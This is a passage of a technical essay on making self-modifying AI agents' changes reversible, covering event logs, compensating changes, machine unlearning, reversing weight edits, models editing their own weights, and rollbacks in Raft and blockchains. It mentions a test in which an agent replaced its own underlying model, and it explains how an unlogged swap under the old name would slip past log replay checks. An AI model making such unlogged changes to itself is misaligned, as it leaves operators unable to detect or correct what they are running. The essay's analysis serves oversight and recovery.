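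Korth and colleagues call a compensation sound if it leaves a state that the dependent transactions (those that read what the faulty one wrote) could have produced by themselves. The airline's compensation isn't sound, though they consider it acceptable. They prove that a compensation is sound if each of its operations commutes with every operation of the dependent transactions, meaning the two operations give the same result in either order.

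The company can therefore ask whether each later entry would have come out the same if the company had withdrawn the rule first. The date repair almost certainly would have, but this assumes that the rule made no difference, since the model had it in its prompt when it wrote the repair. The adapter would have come out differently because the agent trained it on conversations held under the rule, and entry 7 leaves that adapter as it is.

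### Agents that run on a log

Several current agent systems use an event log as their main record. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which keeps the agent's goal, rules, tool calls and output in one log, along with any changes to the rules. Each entry records the person or component that made it and, in most cases, the earlier entry that triggered it. In a demonstration, an agent researched three companies for an investor and produced 671 entries, and a reader can trace a claim in its final memos back to the model call that produced it.

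Language models make replay harder because the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. ActiveGraph avoids this by storing every model reply under a fingerprint of the full request. When a replay reaches the same request, it uses the stored reply instead of calling the model. Fowler had suggested something similar for exchange rates. A program that replays a 5 December purchase on 20 December needs the 5 December rate, so it has to store the rate it originally received.

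ActiveGraph can replay a run in two modes. The permissive mode, which is the default when it loads a run, uses the stored replies wherever the requests match and calls the model again where someone has changed the prompt. The strict mode reruns the agent's steps, compares each new entry with the old one and stops at the first difference. If a strict replay finishes, the log is sufficient to reproduce the run, though the model might not give the same answers today.

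The runtime can also fork a run by copying the log up to a chosen entry and continuing separately from there. Nakajima gives the example of a 200-step run with a change at step 150, where the fork has to run only the steps from 150 onwards. The support company could use a fork to see how its agent behaves without the refund rule before adding entry 7. The fork would save less work than in Nakajima's example, because removing the rule from the prompt changes every later request, so none of the later stored replies would match. The customers' messages would also be a problem, because they answered things the agent would no longer have said.

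Nakajima argues that a log like this suits self-improving agents because it records the changes an agent makes to itself, so an operator can compare the agent's behaviour before and after a change. Nakajima did not build or test a self-improving agent.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a runtime from Amazon whose agents can write new tools for themselves. The researchers wrote the runtime in Lean, a programming language with computer-checked proofs, and proved some properties of its undo. Each agent has an append-only log that only the harness can write to. To rewind an agent, the harness adds a boundary record, which is the rewind marker from the refund example. The retracted records stay in the log, but the harness leaves them out when it computes what the model sees. One of the theorems states that nothing after the target of a rewind survives in the model's view.

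A rewind in L3M also restores files. Before a file tool writes, the harness saves the old contents in Git's storage, grouped by turn, so a rewind to a given turn can put back every file that the agent's tools have changed since. Eisenach and colleagues proved that a saved file comes back exactly as it was, assuming that Git's storage returns the data it was given. That assumption is mild, but it holds only for a limited time, because Git eventually deletes data that nothing refers to, and the harness then can't restore the old contents. The guarantee also covers only the local machine, so a rewind doesn't remove code that the agent has already pushed to another server.

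L3M lets agents take an action without review if it is tame, meaning that the harness can undo it or a person has limited its reach in advance. On 37 command-line tasks, with the same model throughout, agents with only tame tools scored 27.0%, against 41.7% for L3M agents that could also run shell commands unreviewed and 59.5% for Claude Code with its permission checks off. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned L3M, which may explain part of its gap to Claude Code. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much requiring reversibility alone would lower scores, because some tame actions, such as fetching a web page from an approved site, can't be undone.

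The log seems to add little overhead for a single conversation. In *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead in a toolkit for coding agents that stores each conversation as an event log. They took 39,870 entries from 433 conversations in which agents worked on real software problems and ran them through the toolkit's storage code.

| | Median | Longest conversation (358 entries) |
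|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the state from the log | 4.1 ms | 18.9 ms |
| Recover after a crash | 7.4 ms | 32.1 ms |
| Storage | 380 KB | 3.4 MB |

Saving one entry took a median of 0.2 milliseconds, and a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply, so users wouldn't notice the added delay.

### Choosing the right offset

To append a compensating change, you have to know what would offset the fault, and this can be hard even with simple arithmetic. In *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe an employee who gets a 10% raise by mistake and then a correct $5 raise. Suppose the salary was $1,000 a week and rose to $1,100 and then $1,105. Without the mistake it would be $1,005. Resetting it to $1,000 loses the correct raise, and dividing $1,105 by 1.1 gives $1,004.55. Subtracting the $100 that the mistake added gives the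 right answer.

But if the correct raise had been 3% instead of $5, the salary would have gone from $1,100 to $1,133, when it should be $1,030. Subtracting $100 would then give $1,033, which is wrong, while dividing by 1.1 would give the correct salary. The right offset depends on what happened after the mistake, so an offset written at the time of the change can't always be applied later without checking it.

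Stonebraker and colleagues therefore distinguish offsets that software can work out by itself, such as adding back what it subtracted, from those that a programmer has to write and those that a person has to handle case by case. In their experience, code that handles errors and crashes makes up 90% of an application. A self-modifying agent makes changes that no programmer anticipated, so software would be unable to work out most of the offsets by itself. An operator could ask a model to write them, but the machine-written undos in Wang and Qi's test did worse than the saved prompt.

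A compensating change also has to apply to the same records as the original change. Suppose a faulty change gave a raise to everyone in the toy department, and someone joined the department afterwards. An undo that takes the raise away from everyone there now would cut the newcomer's pay, so the log entry should list the people who got the raise. Similarly, if an agent adds a wrong note to the records of every customer in a category, the log entry should list those customers.

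### Entries that depend on the fault

Stonebraker and colleagues consider an outcome correct if it matches the state that would result from going back to the start of the faulty work and rerunning everyone else's work without it. They point out that compensation alone doesn't guarantee this. A database operator can sometimes reach that state by replaying the other transactions, but an agent's operator usually can't, because the other work includes conversations with people and calls to models that would now go differently.

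The log does help to find what depends on a fault. If entry 5 lists the transcripts that went into the adapter, and each transcript identifies the prompt version in use at the time, someone can search for everything the refund rule may have affected. But the search finds too much, because a model reads its whole prompt each time it answers. Every model call after entry 2 therefore depends on the rule in Korth and colleagues' sense, including the calls that produced the date repair. With four hundred later changes, the search may return all of them, and a person still has to judge which ones the rule affected.

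Summaries create dependencies that are easy to overlook. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to read, the toolkit that Wang and colleagues describe adds a summary entry that replaces older entries in the model's view, and it keeps the full log on disk. If the support agent wrote a summary while the rule was in force, the summary may contain a line such as "customers without receipts get refunds up to $50", and withdrawing the rule from the prompt won't remove that line. The company would also have to retract the summary and have the agent write a new one.

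### Growing logs and unlogged changes

An append-only log keeps growing. Nakajima notes that ActiveGraph replays a run of a million entries in full each time, and that long runs will eventually need checkpoints or some way to shorten the log. Judging from the longest conversation that Wang and colleagues measured, a million entries might take about a minute to replay and nearly 10 gigabytes to store, if both grow in proportion to the number of entries. Fowler suggests saving the computed state every night and replaying only the entries added since. This works well, so log-based systems usually have checkpoints too. Deleting the entries before the checkpoint would save space but remove the history that was the reason for keeping a log. Some of those entries may also contain personal data that the company later has to erase.

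A change to the weights can be replayed in two ways. If entry 5 reads "trained an adapter on these transcripts", the operator can repeat the training, which is slow and may not give exactly the same weights, or load the adapter file that the original training produced. Most operators would load the file. So for weights, the log is in practice a list of checkpoints with notes on where each came from, and an operator who loses the files may not be able to rebuild the exact state from the entries.

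The log also omits any change that bypasses it. The OpenHands toolkit keeps some settings, including the one for which actions need the user's approval, in a separate file that it overwrites with each change. The toolkit has a type of log entry for such changes, but an operator can tell from the log when the approval setting changed only if the toolkit wrote an entry.

In Irregular's test, the agent replaced the model that it and the application both ran on. If an agent on a system like ActiveGraph did this without logging it, and gave the new weights the old model's name, a replay would not reveal the change. A request's fingerprint includes the model's name but not its weights, so the replay would find a match for every request and return the old model's recorded replies. Even a strict replay would finish without an error, while customers were getting answers from the new model.

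## Building weight updates that can be taken out again

A compensating change can delete a single rule from a prompt but not from an adapter, so the support company has to keep or drop the agent's whole adapter. An operator can organise training in advance so that one update can be removed without the others. This has to be planned because the obvious method, subtracting what the training added, usually doesn't restore the old model.

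### Why subtraction doesn't undo training

Rounding is part of the problem. A 32-bit number in a computer has about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves 100 million, and

$$(1 + 10^8) - 10^8 = 0.$$

Subtracting an update from a model's weights may not restore the exact originals, because operators often store large models in bf16, a coarse 16-bit format. If a weight is exactly 0.5 and someone adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 0.5, because the next larger number in bf16 is about 0.504. Subtracting 0.001 then gives about 0.498, because the format has finer steps below 0.5. For most weights the two roundings cancel, so the damage may be small.

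The order of training steps does more harm. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at $w = 0$. If each batch of training data has a target, the loss is $(w - \text{target})^2/2$, and the step size is 0.5, then each training step moves the weight halfway to the target.

| | Train on A, then B | Train on B only |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After batch A (target 4) | 2 | |
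| After batch B (target 0) | 1 | 0 |
| After subtracting A's step of +2 | −1 | |

Batch B moved the weight by −1 only because batch A had pushed it up to 2. Subtracting A's step leaves B's correction in place, so the weight ends at −1, whereas a model that never saw A would be at 0. More precise arithmetic wouldn't help, because every update in a training run depends on all the updates before it, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019).

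### A saved base and separate differences

The simplest remedy is never to overwrite the original weights $W_0$. The operator stores each update as a separate difference and computes the weights in use as

$$W = W_0 + D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_n.$$

To remove $D_2$, the operator recomputes the sum without it. Starting from the clean base each time avoids the rounding problem but not the order problem. In the example, where $D_1 = 2$ and $D_2 = -1$, leaving out $D_1$ still gives −1.

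The operator can avoid this by training every difference on the bare base. Batch B's difference is then 0, and removing A's leaves the right answer. But with both in place the weight is 2, when ordinary training would have reached 1, because B's difference was trained without A's and couldn't correct it. Updates that can be removed independently can't build on one another, which is a real loss for a system that is supposed to keep improving.

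Adapters reduce the storage needed for the differences. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 (the inner dimension of its two small matrices) has 65,536, or 256 times fewer. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) recommends this kind of design, in which an operator rolls back by unloading a separate set of parameters and the core model never changes. It compares unloading with attempts to reverse changes made directly to the weights. By default those attempts have no access to the original checkpoint, so the comparison mostly shows the advantage of unloading over direct changes when the operator has lost that checkpoint.

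Operators often merge an adapter into the base weights before serving the model, which makes the update harder to take out. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports that merging a small adapter update into bf16 weights by plain rounding erases most of it, and that what remains changes far fewer weights and points in a different direction. The merged model can also answer differently. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) set its criteria for equivalence in advance. A merged model had to give the same answer as the unmerged one on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts, and its three main scores could differ by no more than 0.02. Only 3 of 51 models passed. An operator who tests an adapter separately and then merges it is therefore serving a slightly different model from the one that passed the tests, and if nobody kept the base weights,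 the operator can no longer restore them exactly.

Separate adapters still need a rule for when each one applies. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes SoLA, a system that corrects facts in a language model and can withdraw each correction.

1. SoLA trains a small adapter on one correction and then freezes it.
2. It stores a key for that adapter, which is the model's internal representation of the end of the question.
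3. When a new question arrives, SoLA compares its representation with all the keys. If the nearest key is close enough, it uses that adapter, and otherwise the base model answers alone.
4. To withdraw a correction, the operator deletes its key.

Luo and colleagues show five corrections made with SoLA. They deleted the keys for four of them, and each time the base model's old wrong answer came back, while the fifth correction remained. For example, the base model placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra, answered Cancer after the edit, and answered Hydra again after the deletion. Five examples are few, but the result nearly follows from the design, since the base weights never changed and SoLA uses at most one adapter per question. Deletion could still fail to restore the old answer if a deleted correction's question lies close to some other key.

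Storing updates under keys that can be deleted suits facts that people ask about in recognisable ways. A habit, such as being generous with refunds, shows up in conversations with little wording in common, so it is hard to see which key an operator would delete to remove it.

### Subtracting logged training steps

An ordinary training run makes thousands of small updates to the same weights and stores none of them. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, propose keeping them. During training, the operator records which examples went into which batch and saves the change that each batch made to the weights. If some examples later have to go, the operator subtracts the changes from every batch that contained them:

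$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{b \in S} \Delta_b,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $S$ for the set of affected batches and $\Delta_b$ for the change from batch $b$.

This is the subtraction that gave −1 in the example, and Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the result differs from a model that never trained on those batches. They argue that the difference is small when few batches are affected, and that a little further training restores performance when there are more. Their aim was privacy, so they tested on two sets of labelled images whether an attacker could still extract information about the deleted data. Subtraction protected the data better than the other methods they tried. Recovery needs a stricter standard, because a model can be secure against such an attack and still behave differently from one that never trained on the data.

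*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that, with this method, performance drops in proportion to the number of affected batches and that larger batches also hurt. This is presumably because subtracting a batch also removes what the model learned from every other example in it.

Suppose one in ten of the support agent's transcripts involves a refund and each batch holds 32 transcripts in random order. Only $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%, of batches would contain no refund, so the company would have to subtract about 97% of the run's updates. It could avoid this by putting the refund conversations in separate batches, but only if it suspected before training that refunds would be a problem.

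The other drawback is storage. At 32 bits per number, 1,000 saved updates take up 40 gigabytes for an adapter with 10 million numbers, which is manageable, but 108 terabytes for a model with 27 billion weights. Graves and colleagues suggest saving only the updates from batches that contain data someone may ask to remove, which again requires a good guess in advance about which data that will be.

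### Retraining only the affected part

Bourtoule and colleagues wanted to get the right answer, the 0 in the example, without retraining everything. They count removal as successful only if training on some data and then removing it produces the same distribution of models as never training on it. They compare distributions because training involves randomness, so two runs on identical data can give different models.

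Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Suppose the operator uses 20 shards with 50 slices each.

1. The operator divides the training data into 20 shards, with each example in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, so an example can influence only one model.
3. It divides each shard into 50 slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the model's state before adding each slice.
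4. When the system has to answer a question, all 20 models answer and the majority wins.

To remove an example in slice 30 of shard 7, the operator loads the state of model 7 from before slice 30, deletes the example, and retrains the model from that point. The other 19 models stay as they are.

| Task | Examples removed | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
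| House numbers in photos (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| General photos (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The speed-ups shrink as removals spread over more shards, and Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many removals as shards. The ImageNet row shows that isolating the shards can also reduce accuracy. Each model there learned from a twentieth of a difficult dataset, and the twenty models voting together did much worse than a single model trained on all of it. Starting each model from one already trained on other data narrowed the gap considerably.

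Researchers still build on SISA. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies it to image classifiers that must forget a whole category. Running 20 complete language models for every customer's question would be very expensive, and it isn't obvious how they would vote on a paragraph of text. Training separate adapters on a shared base model, each with its own part of the data, looks more feasible. Bourtoule and colleagues also show that an operator who knows which data will probably have to be removed can save more work by grouping that data together.

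### Running training backwards

Another idea is to make each training step reversible, so that the operator can run training in reverse without saved copies. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) did this exactly in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*. They needed to visit every intermediate state of training in reverse order to compute how a model's final performance depends on settings such as the step size.

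Plain gradient descent generally can't run backwards. Each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the gradient depends on the old weights. To find the old weights, one would already need to have them. A common variant, gradient descent with momentum, gets around this. It keeps a velocity $v$ for each weight, a decaying average of past gradients, and moves the weight by the velocity:

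$$v' = \gamma v - (1-\gamma)\, g(w), \qquad w' = w + \alpha v'.$$

Here $g(w)$ is the gradient, $\alpha$ the step size and $\gamma$ the decay, often 0.9. After the step, the computer has $w'$ and $v'$. It can subtract $\alpha v'$ from $w'$ to get the old weight, compute the gradient there, and solve for the old velocity:

$$w = w' - \alpha v', \qquad v = \frac{v' + (1-\gamma)\, g(w)}{\gamma}.$$

Reversing the updates works perfectly with exact arithmetic but fails completely with rounding. Each training step multiplies the velocity by 0.9, and rounding discards its last digits. Each backward step then divides by 0.9, which magnifies the error. After 100 backward steps, the division alone has magnified an initial error about 38,000 times. Maclaurin and colleagues see a deeper reason for the failure, which is that training is supposed to lead to a good model from almost any starting point,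 so it has to discard information about where it started.

They solve this by saving only the information that each step would lose. Multiplying by 0.9 loses $\log_2(1/0.9)$ bits, about 0.15 per parameter per step. They collect these fractions of a bit in a buffer, which takes about 200 times less memory than storing every state in full. For the adapter with 10 million numbers, 1,000 steps would need about 190 megabytes instead of 40 gigabytes.

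However, a copy of that adapter from before training takes up 40 megabytes, so an operator who only wants to return to the start should just keep the copy. Reversal is useful if someone may need any step in between. Even then, saving an ordinary copy of the weights roughly every 210 steps would take about as much space as reversal. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a later method that also needs every past training state but recovers them by replay. The method saves some of the states and trains forward again from the nearest earlier one, with the data order and all randomness fixed in advance. The paper rejects reversal because many training methods can't run backwards and numerical precision causes problems in practice.

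Reversal also undoes the newest steps first. To remove batch A but keep the later batch B, the operator has to reverse B, reverse A, and train on B again. In the example this gives the correct 0, but on a real model it means repeating all the training that came after A.

### Estimating an original that nobody kept

All of these methods depend on something saved during training, whether a base, a log of updates, intermediate states or a buffer of lost bits. The operator in Irregular's test might have only the changed weights, and further training may or may not remove the change. Some researchers have tried to estimate the original weights from the changed ones alone, mostly for edits to single facts.

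A popular editing method called ROME changes one fact, such as who the chancellor of Germany is, by adding a rank-one matrix (one column of numbers multiplied by one row) to a matrix inside the model. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, can split any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reasoned that an edit has to be strong to override what the model learned, so it should show up among the largest pieces. They made 310 separate edits, removed the largest pieces of each edited matrix, and checked the model's next word, or fragment of a word. With the 15 largest pieces removed, the results were:

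| Model | Original answer returned | Edited answer remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | 63% | 25% |

In GPT2-XL, the oldest of the four models, the largest piece was almost identical to the edit. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces, and removing only the largest piece restored the original answer 5% of the time.

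Youssef and colleagues can also estimate what an edit inserted. They trained a model on 600 matrices with known edits to produce the inserted answer from the matrix alone, and it did so correctly in at least 88% of new cases on all four models. An operator with no record of a change could use this to find out roughly what it was, if the change was made with the kind of editing they studied. The results don't cover fine-tuning, which Irregular's agent used and which changes many matrices at once.

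Removing the largest pieces also removes every other edit in them. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to undo 50 of 100 edits to a model while keeping the rest. The method multiplies each entry in the largest pieces by a number between 0 and 1. It adjusts these numbers until the model answers questions about the 50 unwanted facts as it would without the largest pieces, with a penalty for disturbing anything else. The paper compares this with removing the pieces entirely and with using an editing method again to change the 50 facts back. For two sets of facts, the table gives the share of GPT2-XL's answers that matched the original model on the undone facts and the edited model on the kept ones.

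| Method | CounterFact, undone | CounterFact, kept | ZsRE, undone | ZsRE, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the largest pieces | 95% | 21% | 99% | 4% |
| Edit the facts back | 85% | 85% | 99% | 47% |
| Shrink selected entries | 96% | 74% | 97% | 77% |

Neither selective method is clearly better. Editing back preserved more of the kept facts on one dataset and far fewer on the other. On CounterFact, with Llama 3 and a newer editing method called AlphaEdit, shrinking restored only 50% of the undone facts and preserved 57% of the kept ones. Someone with the original weights and a list of the 100 edits could load those weights and reapply the 50 good edits. Estimation is worth attempting when those are gone, for instance after an attacker has tampered with a model, though some errors are likely.

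### Models that rewrite their own weights

In November 2026, several groups published studies in which a language model edits its own weights directly, without training. Two of the studies use different methods to undo these edits, and comparing them shows how much each edit's starting point matters.

In the study by Fan and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model works in sessions. In each session, it receives its graded answers to practice problems, can read its own weights and internal states, and can write short programs that change the weights. During the session, the edits apply only to test runs. If the model proposes an edit, the researchers' software tests it once on 256 practice problems that the model couldn't read during the session, and compares the result with the unedited model's. The model then decides whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

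In the first eight sessions, the model submitted three edits. Three other sessions ended with no edit worth keeping, and in the remaining two the model withdrew its edit after testing it. The best submitted edit, from session 8, raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Gains on the practice problems only roughly predicted gains on new ones. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the practice problems, but on the new problems the session 1 edit gained 0.5 points, which could be chance, and the session 8 edit gained 6.6.

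Every session started from the base weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. No edit built on another, so the order problem never arose and loading the base weights undid any edit. The drawback is that session 8's edit contains nothing from session 2's, which had gained 4 points by itself.

Another flaw in the procedure is that the test compares each new edit with the unedited model, not with the model in use. If a ninth session had produced an edit like the first, it could have passed the test and lowered accuracy from 63.8% to about 57.8%. Accuracy did only rise over the eight sessions, as Fan and colleagues report, but partly because the good edits happened to come in a favorable order. Testing against the model in use would fix this with little extra work.

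They also had the model repair a damaged copy of itself. They replaced eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems, and told the model only that some values were corrupted. The model found a weight in that matrix 1,397 times the typical size and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so most of the remaining loss came from the model's changes to matrices that weren't damaged.

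On six sets of image tasks, the repaired copy scored 70.2%, which is 83% of the original's 84.3%. Copying the original would have restored the full score, and it was available because it was the model doing the repairs. Fan and colleagues chose this set-up so that they would know the cause of the fault and could tell a failed repair from an impossible one. The result is impressive as a test of repair skill, but an operator who still has the undamaged model should copy it instead.

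In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights, builds on its own edits. The model proposes a change to a few of its weights, and a fixed program applies the change to a copy and tests it on two separate batches of practice questions. The program keeps the edit if the copy answers enough more questions correctly than the current model across both batches and does no worse on either. The copy then becomes the current model and proposes the next edit. In the best runs, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 11.8% to 62.2%.

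Many of the edits that passed were harmful. In the looser version of the test, with 32 questions per batch and one extra correct answer required, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on a separate set of questions. With 128 questions per batch and three extra correct answers required, a third of such rounds on harder problems still lowered accuracy. Unlike the success-story algorithm, the program never rechecks an edit it has kept, so a bad one stays and later edits build on it. In one run on the harder problems, accuracy fell from 28.4% to 23.4% over eight further rounds. The researchers handled this outside the program by scoring the model after every round and selecting the best round of each run, which amounts to restoring a checkpoint.

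Whether someone can undo such an edit without a checkpoint depends on the operation. The small model could add a number to a block of weights or multiply the block by a number, and either is reversible apart from rounding, unless the multiplier is zero. It could also fill a block with one value or redraw it at random, which destroys the old values. Fan and colleagues compare their model's edits to entries in a programmer's version history, which someone can read and take back. That is true of the best edit, which added 0.5 to one set of numbers in each of 48 layers, but not of the repair, which capped different values at the same limit, so the originals can't be recovered from the result.

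One of Ling and colleagues' successful models differs from the original in only 16 numbers, so saving the 16 old values would make the change fully reversible. A useful log entry would list the positions of the changed weights and their old and new values. The model's own explanation of an edit can't replace this record. One explanation read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from one of its own answers to a practice question.

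### The support agent's adapter

The support company could have used the idea behind SISA by sorting the agent's transcripts by prompt version, training a separate adapter on each group from the same base, and dropping the adapter trained on the weeks when the refund rule was in force. But the agent would also have lost what it learned about delivery times or broken kettles in those weeks. Later groups wouldn't have been entirely clean, because they would have recorded conversations in which the agent was already using the earlier adapter. The company would also have needed a way to use several adapters at once, since adding them together can overshoot, as in the example with one weight.

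A simpler option, which needs less foresight, is for the company to go back to the base model, remove the transcripts in which the refund rule played a part, and train a new adapter on the rest. For a large model, this kind of retraining is the compute-heavy last resort that SISA is designed to avoid, but training an adapter takes far less compute, so here it is probably the best choice. It requires the untouched base weights and the transcripts, each labeled with the prompt version that produced it. If the company merged the adapter into the base and deleted the original file to save space, it would first have to estimate the old weights.

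## Whether history can be erased once many machines hold it

The support company can rewind its agent's log at any time because it keeps the log in one place. Many systems keep copies of the log on several machines so that the service survives if one fails. Deleting an entry then works only if every machine deletes it, and a machine that was off at the time may come back with the entry still in its log. Engineers have a fairly exact rule for when an entry can still be deleted safely, and several blockchains have had to decide what to do after that point.

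### Committed and uncommitted entries

Raft is a method for keeping copies of a log identical, and several companies use it. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, describe a typical group of five servers, which keeps working if any two of them fail. Each server applies the same entries in the same order and so computes the same state. One server at a time acts as leader, and a change goes through these steps:

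1. A client sends a request to the leader, which adds it to its own log as a new entry.
2. The leader sends the entry to the other servers.
3. Once a majority (three of the five) have stored the entry, it counts as committed.
4. The leader applies the entry to its state and only then answers the client.

A leader that crashes after step 1 may have entries at the end of its log that no other server has. The others elect a new leader, which accepts new entries. When the old leader returns, the new one finds the last entry on which their logs agree. The returning server deletes everything after that point and copies the new leader's entries. So Raft does erase history, but only entries for which no client had received a response.

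The voting rules keep a committed entry from being erased. The entry is stored on a majority of servers, and a new leader needs votes from a majority. Any two majorities share at least one server, so at least one voter holds the entry. A server votes only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own, so a candidate without the entry can't win. A leader never deletes anything from its own log, so the entry stays, and the only way to correct it is to add another.

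A log entry can still be overwritten after a majority of servers have stored it, so counting copies isn't enough to tell whether it is committed. Suppose server A leads a group of five, A through E, and crashes after copying an entry to B. E becomes leader with votes from C, D and itself, writes a different entry at the same position in its own log, and crashes too. A returns, becomes leader again and copies its old entry to C, so three servers now hold it. If A crashes again, E can still win an election, because its last entry comes from a later period of leadership than the last entries on B, C and D. E would then overwrite the old entry on all three servers that hold it. Raft therefore treats an old entry as committed only after the leader has also stored an entry from its own period of leadership on a majority of servers.

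If the support company kept its agent's log this way and the leader crashed just after writing the refund rule, the rule might be lost. This would be harmless if the agent reads only committed entries. Once the rule is committed and the agent has paid refunds under it, the company has to append an offsetting entry or a rewind marker instead of erasing the rule.

### Finality on a blockchain

A blockchain is also a log that many machines hold, but the machines usually belong to people who don't know one another. It groups transactions into blocks, each linked to the one before. On Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block, and every computer on the network, or node, accepts the longest valid chain it has seen. Sometimes two miners add a block at about the same time and the chain splits. When one branch grows longer, nodes on the other branch drop their last blocks and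 switch to it. This is called a reorganisation, and it resembles what a returning server does in Raft.

Finality is the point after which nobody can remove a block. In Raft an entry reaches it when it is committed. Bitcoin has no such point, only odds that improve with every block. If a rival group of miners has a share $q$ of the computing power, with $q$ below one half, the chance that it ever makes up a deficit of $z$ blocks is

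$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^z.$$

Rival miners who have 10% of the mining power and start six blocks behind have about a 1 in 530,000 chance of catching up. With more than half of the power, they are certain to catch up eventually, however far behind they start. A block is therefore permanent only as long as most miners want to keep it. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum resist deliberate rewinds because thousands of independent operators are practically impossible to coordinate, though neither is mathematically immune.

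### Bitcoin in August 2010

Bitcoin's miners did once coordinate. On 15 August 2010, block 74,638 contained a transaction that created about 184 billion bitcoins, although the total is never supposed to exceed 21 million. It paid about 92 billion coins to each of two addresses. The sum of the two payments was too large for the 64-bit number that held it and wrapped round to −0.01 coins. The software checked for negative payments but not for a negative total, so it accepted the transaction.

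According to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, corrected software came out within five hours of the discovery. It rejected the faulty block as invalid, so anyone who upgraded went back to block 74,637 and built from there. In lfm's forum thread *overflow bug SERIOUS*, Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, asked people to stop mining until they had upgraded, because every block they added to the faulty chain made it harder for the corrected chain to overtake it. Another user doubted that many would respond, because so much mining ran unattended.

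The two chains grew side by side for some hours. The corrected chain took the lead at block 74,691 the next day, and even old versions of the software then switched to it, because it was now longer and was also valid under their rules.

The reorganisation erased about 50 blocks. Ordinary payments in those blocks went into the corrected chain later, but their confirmations (later blocks built on top) restarted from zero. A shop that had already shipped goods could have lost its money if the buyer spent the same coins elsewhere in the meantime. The miners lost the reward of 50 bitcoins for each erased block, about 2,500 in total. Nobody else had accepted those coins as payment, because Bitcoin doesn't let a miner spend a reward until many more blocks have followed.

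The corrected chain contains no trace of the faulty transaction, so anyone who wants to know what happened has to rely on forum posts and saved copies of the old chain. But nodes that hadn't upgraded still treated the transaction as valid and kept trying to put it into new blocks. Restarting such a node removed the transaction from its pending list, but only until another node sent it again.

### Ethereum and the DAO

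The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the program to drain much of its ether, Ethereum's currency. Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* notes that the stolen ether sat in a contract with a time delay, so the attacker could not yet move it. That left time to discuss a response. By July, rewinding the chain to before the theft would have reversed about a month of everybody's transactions.

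The developers chose to move only the ether at stake. The Ethereum Foundation's *To Fork or Not to Fork* (2016) set out the plan five days in advance. It gave a fixed list of accounts and the number of the block at which all their ether would move to a new contract, where DAO investors could exchange their tokens for ether. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reported on 20 July that the change had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners were working on the chain that included it.

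Ethereum's DAO fork left the theft in the chain's history and moved the money in a later block, though people often call it a rollback. In event-log terms it was a compensating change, but no ordinary transaction could have made it, because the people who controlled the accounts hadn't signed anything. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record, calls it an "irregular state change" and notes that the rest of the protocol stayed the same. A program that recomputes Ethereum's state from its first block needs a special rule for block 1,920,000, where the change was made.

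The change cost the attacker the ether, at least on the main chain. A minority, around 20% of the network by Blockworks' estimate, rejected the change and kept the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker's ether stayed where it was. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned it on both chains. A payment signed for one chain could also be valid on the other, and Buterin warned users of the old chain that someone might copy their payments across. (This is known as a replay attack and has nothing to do with replaying an event log.)

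Ethereum has not made another such change, even after thieves took $620 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022 and $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

### Flow and Cronos

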